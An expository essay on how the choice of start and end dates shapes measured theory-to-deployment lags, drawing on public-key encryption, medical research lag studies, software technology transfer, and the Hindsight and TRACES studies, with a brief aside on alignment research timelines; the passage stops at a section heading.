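# Choosing start and end points when measuring theory-to-deployment lags

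## What a theory-to-deployment lag measures

Public-key encryption is the mathematics that lets a web browser and a website agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. Its theory-to-deployment lag is 19 years if measured from 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a workable method, to 1995, when shoppers could send a card number over an encrypted browser connection. The lag is 56 years if measured from 1970, when James Ellis proposed the idea in a secret report at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, to October 2026, when DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that Google's browser asks all users by default before it opens an unencrypted connection.

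Both counts are correct. A theory-to-deployment lag is the number of years between a chosen start event in a theory's history and a chosen end event in its use:

lag = end date − start date

The dating rule is the pair of events chosen to mark the start and end of a lag. Disagreements about a lag are nearly always about this rule, because the subtraction is trivial. In the example, the two answers differ by 37 years, of which 6 come from moving the start and 31 from moving the end.

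### Nine dating rules

A count can start at the first idea, the correct definition, or the efficient construction. The first idea is the earliest recorded statement of the goal or central insight, however informal. The correct definition is the first formal statement of the desired property that later work kept. The efficient construction is the first method that achieves the property efficiently enough for use in real systems.

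This division matches how the work proceeds, at least in cryptography. McDaniel and Koushanfar (2023), in the *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0 Vision Statement* they compiled for the US National Science Foundation, describe theoretical cryptography as identifying a capability, rigorously defining its security requirements and then designing mechanisms that provide it. They add that the first mechanism is typically a proof of concept, often too slow or too awkward to deploy. The word "efficient" is needed because a construction that exists only on paper can be many years older than one practical enough to run.

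At the other end, the first product is the first use outside research by people who rely on the result. A standard is a specification published by a recognised body that others can implement. Default use means that most users get the protection without choosing it. The National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020), a report on how computing research reaches the US economy, similarly distinguishes "initial commercial deployment" from "eventual business breakthrough", with an unpredictable and sometimes long wait between them. Default use is the hardest of these events to put a date on, because somebody has to decide what "most" means. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the encrypted share of Chrome page loads had already reached 95 to 99% around 2020, six years before Chrome's warning about unencrypted sites became the default.

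Any of the three starts can be paired with any of the three ends, so there are nine rules. To compare them, let *a* be the years from first idea to correct definition, *b* from definition to efficient construction, *c* from construction to first product, *d* from product to standard, and *e* from standard to default use.

| Start of the count | End: first product | End: standard | End: default use |
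|---|---|---|---|
| First idea | a + b + c | a + b + c + d | a + b + c + d + e |
| Correct definition | b + c | b + c + d | b + c + d + e |
| Efficient construction | c | c + d | c + d + e |

Only *c* appears in all nine cells. The longest lag exceeds the shortest by *a + b + d + e*, so the rules will roughly agree if a theory spent most of its history with a good method but no product. They will disagree if most of the years went into finding the right definition or getting a finished product to everybody. Events do not always happen in this order. Engineers sometimes have a working method before anyone can define what it secures, and a committee can publish a standard before a company ships anything. In such cases, one of the intervals is negative. The sums still hold, but the longest and shortest lags may no longer be in the corner cells.

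Measuring a lag between theory and deployment assumes that the deployed technology came out of the theory, and no choice of dates can fix a case where it didn't. AES, a cipher that computers everywhere use to scramble data, has a theoretical counterpart called a pseudorandom function, a keyed procedure whose outputs nobody without the key can efficiently tell from random ones. But McDaniel and Koushanfar point out that AES has essentially no theoretical security guarantees, and they list closing that gap as open research. Using the spread of AES to date the deployment of pseudorandom-function theory would therefore mean dating an event that arguably has not happened.

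### Four theories in plain words

Before public-key encryption, two people who wanted to write in cipher first had to exchange a secret key, for instance by courier. In Diffie and Hellman's method, they instead agree openly on a large prime number *p* and a base *g*. One picks a secret number *x* and sends the remainder when *g*^*x* is divided by *p*. The other picks a secret number *y* and sends the remainder when *g*^*y* is divided by *p*. Each raises the number received to the power of their own secret and divides by *p*, which leaves both with the remainder of *g*^*xy* as their key. An eavesdropper sees both messages but has to work out *x* or *y* from them, so the method's security depends on how hard that is. In related schemes, each user publishes one key and keeps another private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt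 it.

**Differential privacy** lets an organisation publish statistics about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about a single member. The organisation adds random noise to each answer, enough that the answer would look much the same had any one person stayed out of the data. Formally, a procedure *M* has the property if, for any two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and for any set of outputs *S*,

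Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

In differential privacy, setting ε to 0.1 means that one person's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy but adds more noise, which critics say can ruin the statistics. Harvard's engineering school traces the theory to a 2006 paper by Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith. It credits the US Census Bureau's use of the method on its 2020 data with pushing it into wider practice. Google also uses differential privacy in the Maps feature that shows how busy a place is.

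Error-correcting codes protect a message from accidental damage, such as a scratch on a disc or static on a radio link, rather than keeping it secret. The sender adds redundant symbols, and the receiver uses them to repair the damage. The simplest code repeats every bit three times and takes a majority vote, which corrects one flipped bit in each group but triples the length. Richard Hamming found a much more efficient code, with three check bits for every four bits of data. Each check covers a different selection of the bits, so the pattern of failed checks shows which bit flipped. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that every noisy channel has a definite rate below which codes can make errors as rare as one likes. His proof showed that such codes exist but did not provide one that engineers could use.

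**Lattice-based cryptography** is a newer form of public-key encryption. A lattice is a regular grid of points. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in several hundred, and the encryption relies on that difficulty for its security. A common version hides a secret list of numbers **s** in the equations **b** = **As** + **e**, where **A** is a public table of numbers, **e** is a list of small random errors, and all results are remainders on division by a fixed number. School algebra would recover **s** if there were no errors, but each step of the algebra magnifies the errors until they hide the answer.

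Lattice-based methods are attractive because cryptographers expect them to withstand a large quantum computer, which would break the older public-key methods. The field has a standard for agreeing on keys, ML-KEM, but its rollout is unfinished. In December 2026, Google's Chrome security team was still urging website operators to adopt a hybrid of ML-KEM and an older method (*Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, 2026).

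### Why anyone wants the number

Research funders want to know the lag because a benefit is worth less the later it comes. If £1 of research produced £4 of benefit *L* years later, the annual return *r* would satisfy (1 + *r*)^*L* = 4. The return would be about 15% a year if *L* were 10, and about 6% if *L* were 25. A funder would therefore reach different verdicts on the same project if one dating rule gave a lag of 10 years and another gave 25. Strictly, the funder needs to know when the money was paid out and when the benefits began. None of the six events matches either date exactly, so in practice people use the nearest event they can find a record of.

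*Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research* put public and charitable spending at £15 billion between 1970 and 2009, the lag from funding to impact at 15 years, and the yearly return from health gains at about 10%. The lag determines which spending is matched with which benefits. With a 15-year lag, health gains from 1991 to 2010 are credited to spending from 1976 to 1995. *Systematic review of methods for evaluating healthcare research economic impact* found no general consensus on how long to wait before evaluating research. Some researchers proposed three to five years, while a 2008 British study suggested 9 to 14 years for mental health research. By that estimate, an evaluation after three to five years would miss most of the benefits of mental health research.

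People choosing what to work on in AI alignment also want to know the lag. Alignment theory is mathematical or conceptual work meant to explain or guarantee that AI systems pursue intended goals, and it is useful only if it arrives before the systems that need it. *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long worked on such theory, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase for this, "philosophy with a deadline". Somebody who expects very capable AI in five years and believes that theories take forty years to reach practice has a strong reason to work on something else. If the lag is actually eight years, the decision is much closer, and help from AI or a modest error in the forecast could change it.

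### Where people disagree

The same MIRI essay shows how much the length of the lag depends on the start point. Its model case is causality. Philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone can learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that data can sometimes reveal causes without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that does it in seconds. The lag is centuries if measured from the philosophers but short if measured from Pearl. The argument for the early start is that someone who has only a vague question today still has to do the kind of work the philosophers did. The argument against it is that nearly every theory has some vague precursor, so a historian can move the start back almost as far as they like.

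Reinvention makes the start point harder to choose. Computer companies built virtual machines in the 1960s to share one computer among many users, and academics reinvented them in the 1990s in the form that led to cloud computing, so the lag could start in either decade. The National Academies treat this kind of reinvention as a common pattern.

One difficulty with starting from the definition is that people can wrongly believe they have one. MIRI gives the example of Solomonoff induction, an idealised recipe for prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. Some sophisticated thinkers took it for a complete solution to the problem of inductive inference, but MIRI argues that it leaves part of the problem out. Nobody can check, in the year a definition appears, whether later work will keep it, which is a problem for forecasters but matters little to historians.

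Security engineers have a good argument for ending the lag at default use. An attacker needs only one unencrypted connection, as Thompson and colleagues stress, so a mostly encrypted web still leaves people exposed. The best argument against this end date, also found in their account, is that many of the organisations still on unencrypted connections did not face an especially hard migration but had not given it attention. A lag measured to default use therefore includes years of other people's neglect, and it is hard to see why those years should count against the theory.

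A separate question is which theories to include in the sample. The National Research Council's *Innovation in Information Technology* (2003) describes cases in which fundamental research led, 10 to 15 years later, to new product categories that became billion-dollar industries. These histories are useful, but they cover only successful research, so generalizing from them to all theories introduces survivorship bias. Even the list of known users can mislead. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a doctoral thesis on differential privacy, notes that practice has largely lagged behind theory and that the examples researchers cite almost always come from very large organisations, but acknowledges that selection bias may contribute to that impression.

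This history may not carry over to alignment theory. The National Academies found that the time from basic research to commercial impact varies widely and is hard to predict in advance, which weakens any forecast for a single new theory. AI may also be changing the stretches unequally. In March 2026, David Demitri Africa predicted in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI would almost fully automate well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months. Africa expected only a modest gain, perhaps a factor of two, in turning a fuzzy concern into a precise question, with no step change for 18 months, and admitted that the quantitative evidence on this was thin. If that is right, *b* shrinks much faster than *a*, and old lags counted from the efficient construction would be a poor guide to a field whose researchers are still looking for definitions.

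*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a post on the Alignment Forum, goes further. It argues that even if theory would take humans decades to put to use, it is still worth starting, because AI systems could take over an unfinished research agenda and would need one to point them in a useful direction. On that view, the historical lag is nearly irrelevant, and the important thing is how clearly people have stated the problem by the time of the handover. One commenter accepted that a half-finished paper is probably better than none, but guessed that short timelines still make such work about 10 times less useful. Their main worry was that each hour spent on deep theory is an hour not spent on the AI systems that already exist. The commenter added that the agenda might point the wrong way, and that handing it to an AI could then entrench the mistake.

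## How medicine and software both arrived at 17 years with different dates

*Transforming the practice of medicine through team science* gives a much-quoted figure for medicine, an average of 17 years between a biomedical discovery and its use in the clinic, and adds that such a wait would be unfathomable in other industries. Yet in 1985, software engineers had reported a mean lag of 17 years in their own industry. The two counts start and stop at quite different events, so the match is weak evidence that ideas in general take 17 years to reach use, and it gives forecasters little reason to apply the number to any new theory.

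### Three medical estimates

Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) searched for papers that quantified the delays between health research and its use. They found 23, few of them comparable, because the researchers had used different start and end points. Three of the estimates came to 17 years, but each was a different kind of figure. Balas and Boren added up average delays between original research and its use in practice. Grant and colleagues traced the papers behind five advances in newborn care back through four generations of citations. These spanned 13 years for artificial surfactant (a substance that keeps premature lungs open), 21 for intravenous feeding and 17, the typical value, for each of the other three. Wratschko measured from a drug's discovery to its sale, and 17 years was the maximum in a range that began at 10.

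These six rows from the table that Morris and colleagues compiled include all three estimates:

| Subject | Start | End | Typical years | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Various treatments | Original research | Use in practice | 17 | not given |
| Newborn care | Oldest paper in the citation chain | Most recent paper | 17 | 13 to 21 |
| Drugs | Discovery | Sale | 12 | 10 to 17 |
| Heart disease | Publication | Clinical guideline | 13 | 9 to 14 |
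| US drugs | Clinical testing | Marketing approval | 7.5 | not given |
| US drugs | Enabling scientific research | Arrival on the market | 28 | 11 to 67 |

The last two rows both follow American drugs to the market. The samples differ, but most of the gap between 7.5 and 28 years must come from the start date, since the 7.5-year count begins with tests on people and the 28-year count with the science that made the drug conceivable. Of the 23 papers, only Balas and Boren's followed research all the way to use in practice.

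The choice of start and end dates affects the estimated return on research. In 2008 the Health Economics Research Group at Brunel University and its partners estimated that £1 of public or charitable money spent on heart research in Britain earned the equivalent of 39p a year for ever. Better health accounted for 9p of that, and gains to the wider economy for the rest. The 9% return on health assumed a lag of 17 years. With a lag of 10 years it rose to 13%, and with 25 years it fell to 6%. The rows above include a reasonable dating rule for almost any lag between 10 and 25 years.

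### How Balas and Boren built their number

Balas and Boren, in *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (2000), did not follow any treatment from the laboratory to the clinic. They took nine procedures, among them flu vaccination, mammography and beta blockers after a heart attack, and looked up the year of each one's landmark trial and its latest reported rate of use. Dividing the rate by the years since the trial gave a yearly gain, which averaged 3.2 percentage points. At that pace, a procedure that nobody used at the time of the trial would reach half of patients in

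50 ÷ 3.2 = 15.6 years

Balas and Boren put the time from a trial's publication to its use in practice at 15.6 years. Other people's studies suggested that evidence takes at least 6.3 years to get into reviews and textbooks, so Balas and Boren assigned the remaining 9.3 years to the step from textbook to practice. The rest of the 17 years, a little over a year, presumably comes from the wait before publication. They also had figures for that wait from one Spanish journal, where accepted papers took about 316 days to appear in 1982 and 206 days in 1992.

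Morris and colleagues object that one of the borrowed studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years, but Balas and Boren used only the low end. They也 say that using the whole range turns 17 years into 17 to 23. This correction is unsound because Balas and Boren calculated the step from textbook to practice by subtraction instead of measuring it separately. If evidence took 13 years to reach the textbooks, the final step would shrink from 9.3 years to under 3, and the total would still be 17.

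The averaging is a more serious weakness. Dating each figure to the year of its cited report reproduces the average of 3.2 points a year, but the procedures spread at very different rates. At its own rate, cholesterol screening would have reached half of patients in about 8 years, while clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks would have needed 45. Averaging the nine separate times gives 20 years instead of 15.6. Balas and Boren averaged the speeds and then converted the result into a time, a method in which a few fast procedures can greatly shorten the estimate. Their data would therefore support a headline of about 21 or 22 years just as well as 17, with the same start and end dates.

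Later writers kept the number but counted from an earlier starting point. *Crossing the Quality Chasm*, a 2001 National Academies Press report on American health care, cites Balas and Boren for a lag of about 15 to 20 years from the discovery of a better treatment. *Transforming the practice of medicine through team science* also counts from discovery. But treatments are discovered before landmark trials test them, often long before, so a true count from discovery would have to be longer.

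### Redwine and Riddle's 17 years

Samuel Redwine and William Riddle (1985) wanted to know how long a new software idea takes to become commonplace. They gathered 14 case studies, which ranged from compilers and the Unix operating system to an Air Force regulation on acquiring software, and placed each on a scale of six phases. Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, sets out the boundaries between them:

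| Phase | What marks its end |
|---|---|
| Basic research | A key idea or a clear statement of the problem |
| Concept formulation | A clear solution, in a paper or a demonstration |
| Development and extension | Usable functions |
| Internal enhancement and exploration | Use outside the group that developed it |
| External enhancement and exploration | Substantial evidence of value |
| Popularization | Milestones at 40% and 70% of the community |

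The study's cases took 11 to 23 years, with a mean of 17. Accounts of the study differ on what those years cover. *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (Pfleeger, 1999) starts the count at concept formulation and stops it when popularization "could be considered". Locklear starts the 23-year case one phase earlier, at basic research. A lecture slide on the study, *Adoption rate* (1998), starts from the "idea".

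Redwine and Riddle also reported an average of 7.5 years, and the difference between Pfleeger's and Locklear's accounts matters more here. Pfleeger describes the 7.5 years as the time a developed technology took to become widely available, which sounds like an extra stage after the 17 years and would bring the total to 24.5. Locklear describes them as the time from a developed technology to popularization, which would place them inside the 17 years and leave 9.5 for getting from an idea to something that works. Locklear's version fits the study's phases better. Two phases separate a developed technology from popularization, and the study put the internal one at roughly 4 to 5 years on average, which leaves a plausible 3 or so for the external one. Adding 7.5 to 17 therefore probably counts the same years twice.

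The sample was also small and incomplete. By 1985 only six of the 14 technologies had reached popularization, so at most six could supply a complete span. The other eight were censored, meaning that the study ended before they reached that point. Redwine and Riddle warned that they had too few cases to establish a normal time, and that it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to predict one technology's timeline from those of others. Pfleeger adds that they defined "technology" loosely. A regulation can become common practice because the Air Force orders it, whereas a programming method spreads only if people are persuaded to use it.

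### Is the agreement more than a coincidence?

The software count runs from an idea to something like a first product. Balas and Boren's count starts after a treatment has been through a major trial and ends when half of patients receive it, which is close to default use. The two intervals hardly overlap, so a technology that took 17 years by each count would need about 34 years to get from idea to majority use. Two fields that moved at the same speed would produce matching figures only if the early stage took as long as the late stage, and neither study gives any reason to expect that.

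Morris and colleagues suggest one reason the match might not be a coincidence. Long lags are hard to measure because citation indexes, other records and people's memories go back only so far, which caps the estimates and pushes the averages together. This explanation fits software well. The field got its name at a NATO conference in 1968, exactly 17 years before Redwine and Riddle published, and most of their cases dated from the 1960s and 1970s, so a lag of 40 years could not have shown up. It also fits some of the medical evidence. Cockburn and Henderson used narrative histories of drug discoveries and found lags of up to 67 years, and Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2008) traced famous treatments back to their first description and found a typical lag of 24 years.

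The ceiling cannot explain Balas and Boren's 17-year figure, though, because their method extrapolates from rates of use, and missing records would not have stopped it from returning 30 or 45 years. Coincidence seems a good enough explanation for that figure. The 23 medical papers measured dozens of intervals, many between 5 and 30 years long, and it would be odd if none of them agreed. The software result should not be treated as independent confirmation of the medical one, and neither should be used as a baseline for mathematics.

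### Dating many events instead of two

The main remedy is to record a series of dates and report the time between them. For medical research, Trochim and colleagues (2011) proposed a list of "process markers", which are datable events such as the first study in animals, the first in humans, the patent application, regulatory approval and inclusion in health policy. Researchers then do not need to settle when the work began. They can compare two histories that share a pair of markers, and join short segments into longer ones.

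Hanney and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, tried to apply the scheme to seven cases from heart disease and mental health. They found that a full set of markers would require an unfeasible amount of data. The scheme also seemed to assume one key study at each stage, which suits a drug better than a talking therapy tested in dozens of small trials. From nearly 200 possible markers they kept 11, which they called calibration points, choosing events with clear dates and generally available records. The 11 run from the research proposal and the first patient recruited, through publication, patents, reviews and regulatory approval, to first routine use, national guidance, a decision to pay for the treatment and finally standard practice. First routine use, national guidance and standard practice correspond roughly to a first product, a standard and default use.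 They had no precise definition of standard practice either, and noted only that it would vary by intervention.

They also stopped assuming that each stage of research begins only after the previous one ends. They divided each case into parallel tracks and counted a stage only until activity began on the next track. For example, a community study of screening for abdominal aortic aneurysms, dangerous swellings in the body's main artery, began in 1984 and reported in 1991. A large randomised trial had already started in 1989, so the study contributes five years instead of seven. Stages measured this way can be added together without counting any year twice, which isn't guaranteed when adding averages from separate studies.

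To make the cases comparable, Hanney and colleagues started each count at "discovery", the moment when researchers had defined a clear intervention and selected it for testing. They ended it at the start of a concerted national roll-out in the UK. Some of the dates are estimates.

| Case | Years from "discovery" to UK implementation |
|---|---|
| Amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug | 23 |
| Olanzapine, an antipsychotic | 20 |
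| Screening for aortic aneurysms | 26 |
| Evidence on passive smoking to widespread smoking bans | 39 |
| Link between smoking and illness to ban on television advertising | 26 |
| Link between smoking and illness to widespread advertising ban | 54 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for depression | 49 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for schizophrenia | 48 |
| Early intervention for schizophrenia | 18 |

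Every figure in the table is above 17 years. Hanney and colleagues give two reasons. They followed each intervention from discovery to use, whereas some earlier work averaged the ages of papers cited in guidelines, and many earlier studies chose narrower start and end points. The two advertising rows have the same start point but differ by 28 years because one ends at a partial ban and the other at a broad one.

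The measured lag also depends on the start point, and Hanney and colleagues concede that their choice is "to some extent arbitrary". The lag for olanzapine is 20 years in the table but 28 in their fuller history of the drug, which runs from early research to a recommendation by NICE, the body that advises the British health service on treatments. The 28 years also partly reflect when the government set up NICE, since no treatment could have received its recommendation before 1999.

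The breakdown by stage is more useful than the totals. Amlodipine took 6 years to go from first synthesis to a large late-stage trial, and the first published review of the research came 10 years after that. In the aneurysm case, the wait between such a trial and a review took 14 of the 26 years. A funder who saw only the totals might try to speed up laboratory work, even though more than half of the aneurysm lag came after late-stage trials had begun.

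### Elapsed time and avoidable delay

A long stage can be necessary. Aneurysm screening finds swellings in some men that would never have burst, and surgery then exposes these men to serious risk without benefit. Only a large trial could establish whether screening did more good than harm, and such a trial takes years. Hanney and colleagues therefore recommend calling the whole interval "elapsed time" and reserving "lag" for delays that better policy could have prevented. A theory-to-deployment lag, as defined earlier, is elapsed time in their sense and does not imply that anyone was slow.

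They did find some avoidable delays. Cognitive behavioural therapy reached British patients late partly because the health service had too few trained therapists, and the government shortened the wait by paying to train more. Treatments can also be adopted too early. Morris and colleagues point out that doctors gave lidocaine to heart-attack patients as a precaution for 25 years with no evidence that it worked. A study of lags would have counted this as a quick success. Pfleeger describes a similar pattern in software, where organisations invested heavily in programming tools that later disappeared from the market.

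The distinction between necessary and avoidable years is sensible but hard to apply, and two historians could agree on every date yet disagree about how many years were avoidable. The answer depends on how much risk people will accept. HIV drugs had unusually short development times after the US regulator let companies apply for approval without completing large trials, so years that looked necessary for other drugs could be skipped for patients who had few alternatives. Hindsight also distorts the judgment, because research that waited for funding looks neglected once it has succeeded, but the funders did not know which projects would succeed.

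Dating many events is expensive. Hanney and colleagues needed considerable resources for seven histories, and admit that even these may be incomplete. For the olanzapine history, they had to get the date of the animal tests from court papers in a later patent dispute. The cases were too varied to support firm conclusions about policy, and the team had picked them partly because it expected to make quick progress on them. All seven had also reached patients, so dating more events does not by itself reduce survivorship bias. A larger set of histories would need a consortium of funders. As cheaper alternatives, Hanney and colleagues suggest having software extract dates from the published literature or studying one short segment, such as ethics approval, across many projects.

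Much of this work is easier in cryptography and coding theory, because papers, standards and software releases usually have public dates. A database can supply the year of every publication on public-key encryption, for example, but a person still has to make the harder judgment of which one first contained the idea.

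## Starting the count at the first idea

The best reason to start at the first idea is that it counts all the work a result needed. Any later start leaves out years in which somebody was paying researchers who had nothing to show yet. Take the heart-lung machine, which keeps a patient alive while surgeons repair the heart. Comroe and Dripps's *Ben Franklin and Open Heart Surgery* (1974) points out that no such pump could work unless the blood stayed liquid. Jay McLean discovered heparin, which prevents clotting, by accident around 1916, as a student working on a substance that makes blood clot, but pure heparin became available only in 1934. John Gibbon, a surgeon, began work on a heart-lung machine that year and first operated successfully with it in 1953. Whoever paid for McLean's research therefore waited about 37 years for open-heart surgery. Someone funding similar work today who counted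 from 1934 would expect to wait only about half as long.

### Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s, two American studies traced finished technologies back to the research behind them. They reached nearly opposite conclusions about undirected science, meaning research done to understand something rather than to solve a practical problem.

The US Department of Defense ran the first of these studies, and its Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering published the final report, *Project HINDSIGHT*, in 1969. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and pieces of military equipment, including Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a cargo aircraft and a howitzer, for science or technology that each one's predecessor had lacked. They asked the people who used a new component where it had come from, then asked the source they named the same question, and continued until they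 reached the originator. Each "event" they recorded was a new idea plus the work that first tested it. They documented 710 events, which they estimated was a third to a half of what a more exhaustive search might have found.

The teams classed 91% of the 710 events as technology and 9% as science. In 98% of the science events, the scientist had been working on a recognised practical problem, so only one or two events came from undirected science.

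The start rule helped to produce this result. The teams traced a technology back only to the development of the previous weapon, or to about 1945 if that weapon had not used it, though they accepted some science from as early as 1935. This included the invention of the transistor in 1947 but excluded the quantum mechanics of the 1920s, although Hindsight's final report concedes that people "unversed in wave mechanics" could hardly have invented the transistor. The report puts the usual delay for directed basic research at about nine years, but at 20 years or more for some undirected research. A window of about 20 years would therefore tend to miss this slower research.

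The National Science Foundation, which funds much undirected research, commissioned a reply from the IIT Research Institute, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). *TRACES* covers the history of five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (a way of trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas to study them). It typically looks back about 50 years, and sometimes much further. Its history of ferrites, for instance, runs from crystal chemistry in 1895 to computer memory in the early 1950s. About 70% of the events it identifies were "non-mission" research, its term for undirected work.

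| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| Cases | 20 military systems | 5 civilian innovations |
| Earliest events | About 1945 for technology, 1935 for science | 1850s |
| Latest events | During development of the weapon | The innovation itself |
| Undirected share of events | About 0.2% | About 70% |

### How much of the gap came from the start date

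The dates of the events in TRACES allow a rough test. By 20 years before an innovation, 70% of its non-mission events had already happened, against 38% of its mission-oriented ones. So out of every 100 events, 70 were non-mission, and 21 of those fell within the last 20 years. Of the other 30 events, at least 19 must have fallen in the same period, and possibly all 30, depending on how many were late-stage development. If the researchers had looked back only 20 years, the non-mission share would have been between

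21 ÷ (21 + 30) = 41% and 21 ÷ (21 + 19) = 53%

The start date therefore explains 17 to 29 points of a 70-point gap, which is substantial but less than half.

The end dates differed too. Hindsight's teams kept counting events while engineers developed the weapon, and 60% of the events for the Minuteman II missile came after development began. If TRACES had also counted past the innovation, and later engineering work had made up 60% of the events in its window, the non-mission share would have dropped to between 16% and 21%. This adjustment is crude because the start of weapons development is not quite the same milestone as a civilian innovation, but it still leaves undirected research far above 0.2%.

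The rest must come from which cases the researchers chose and how they classified events. Hindsight's sample included two nuclear warheads, but for security reasons the team examined only their non-nuclear parts. The team acknowledged in its final report that a study of the first atomic bomb would have looked quite different, because a few physicists such as Einstein and Fermi contributed so much to it. Comparing each weapon with its predecessor also excluded any older idea that both used. Sherwin and Isenson reported in *Project Hindsight* (*Science*, 1967) that only 10% of the innovations behind the improvements existed when engineers designed the earlier weapon. That partly reflects fast technical progress, but the design of the comparison made a low figure likely.

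Classification is harder to assess. Hindsight's teams counted research as mission-oriented if it addressed an identifiable general problem, which is a broad test. In TRACES, a separate group classified the events for each innovation, and the study defined non-mission research as work done "without special regard for its application". Research on semiconductors at a telephone company could fall under either heading. Hindsight's teams also gave every event equal weight, so the transistor counted the same as a method of welding aluminium for a howitzer. They argued that transistors would be useless in a missile's computer if the computer's other parts were still bulky and unreliable. That shows the other parts were necessary, but not that they were as hard to invent as the transistor or as useful elsewhere.

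Hindsight's window can reasonably be defended, but its charts can't rule out an earlier peak in events. The charts show events becoming steadily rarer going back from about five years before development, so there is no sign of a large amount of weapons work just outside the window. In TRACES, however, non-mission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Hindsight's leaders suggested that researchers could cover a longer period by chaining comparisons, or by comparing a military radio from 1966 with one from 1916, although almost every part would differ and the older history would be hard to reconstruct.

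Comroe and Dripps objected that the scientists who answered Hindsight, including those behind TRACES, had chosen their own examples. They instead asked doctors to name the most important advances in heart and lung medicine since 1945. Open-heart surgery headed almost every list, and Comroe and Dripps identified 25 bodies of knowledge it had required. Polling doctors made it harder for the pair to pick cases that favoured basic research, but the doctors were still naming only successes. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* notes that other researchers have challenged the pair's methods and their conclusion that medical progress depends on basic research.

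The timing in TRACES also qualifies the funder's argument for the early start. By interpolation from its figures, half of the non-mission events had happened by about 25 years before the innovation, and half of the mission-oriented events by about 15 years before. If every event cost the same, the median wait for non-mission funding was about 25 years, even though the history of ferrites covers more than 50. Counting from the first idea gives the right wait for whoever funded the earliest work but overstates it for nearly every other funder. The cost of that early work also shouldn't be assigned to a single product, since more than 80% of Hindsight's events were used in more than one weapon.

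### Dating a drug from its first description

To get a start date that other people could check, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues looked up the first publication or patent describing how to prepare, isolate or synthesise each of 32 treatments. Each treatment was backed by at least one study from 1990 to 2004 with 1,000 or more citations. The median time from the first description to the earliest highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half of the cases took 14 to 44 years.

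They then moved the start back to the first description of any drug in the same class, since early work may use a related compound. The median lag rose by only three years, to 27, but the middle half of the lags now ranged from 21 to 50 years. The lower end of that range rose most, by seven years, which suggests that some of the apparently quick successes were new drugs in older classes.

The biggest difference was between treatments whose benefits were later wholly or partly refuted, which had a median lag of 44 years, and those whose benefits held up, which had a median of 17. Science-Based Medicine, a blog on medical evidence, gives the 17-year figure more exactly as 16.5 years, or 22 when counted from the first drug in the class. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues point out that vitamin E, oestrogens and flavonoids had been available for decades before observational studies in the 1990s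 reported implausibly large benefits from them. They advise extra caution when someone claims a large new benefit for an old treatment.

Vitamin E had been known for decades before somebody thought of using it as a heart drug. The first description of a chemical is easy to date, but it can come long before the first idea of how to use it. For old substances with new uses, the 24-year figure partly measures the time before anyone thought of the new use.

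*The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a blog post on the study, argues that the sample's threshold of 1,000 citations favours treatments for common or prominent diseases. It notes that bone marrow transplants and the antibody drugs used against cancer did not qualify. The study's end point is also a famous paper rather than a treatment in regular use, so the 24 years do not measure the lag to first product, standard or default use.

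### Ideas rarely have a clear first date

The main objection to starting at the first idea is that historians can nearly always find an earlier precursor. The review of medical research that found three different lags of 17 years also cites Comroe and Dripps as reporting a lag of 306 years for the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing where the count starts.

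In their 1974 article, Comroe and Dripps trace the ECG to Benjamin Franklin, who learned in 1752 that lightning and the electricity stored in a jar are the same thing. Willem Einthoven published his first recordings from a much more sensitive instrument 150 years later, in 1902. The ECG Library's *A (not so) brief history of electrocardiography* starts in 1600 with William Gilbert, an early investigator of electricity. Counting from Gilbert makes the lag 302 years, so the figure of 306 may well start with him and end a few years after Einthoven's first recordings. Other historians might start around 1660, when Otto von Guericke built a static electricity generator. But Augustus Waller recorded a human ECG in 1887, only 15 years before Einthoven's publication, and according to Comroe and Dripps, doctors adopted the technique quickly after that.

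A stricter definition, under which the first idea must state the goal or an insight specific to it, would remove most of this range. Gilbert and Franklin neither tried to record a heartbeat nor suggested that anyone should, so the count for the ECG would start in the nineteenth century. Even under this definition, the start date can be disputed. Science-Based Medicine describes Judah Folkman's 1971 proposal to treat cancer by cutting off a tumour's blood supply, which took about 30 years to produce a drug for patients. Other scientists had suspected decades earlier that tumours need new blood vessels, but Folkman was the first to propose explicitly that doctors attack them. Starting in 1971 seems right, though someone who cares more about the insight than the goal could reasonably choose the earlier date.

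A long lag can also have a clear starting point. Vesalius demonstrated artificial ventilation in 1543, and physiologists used it routinely in the nineteenth century, but surgeons did not ventilate patients with open chests until 1915, 372 years after the demonstration. X-rays, by contrast, had their own medical journal within months of Röntgen's report in December 1895. Vagueness about the first idea explains some very long lags, but it doesn't explain the difference between these two cases.

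### When public-key encryption began

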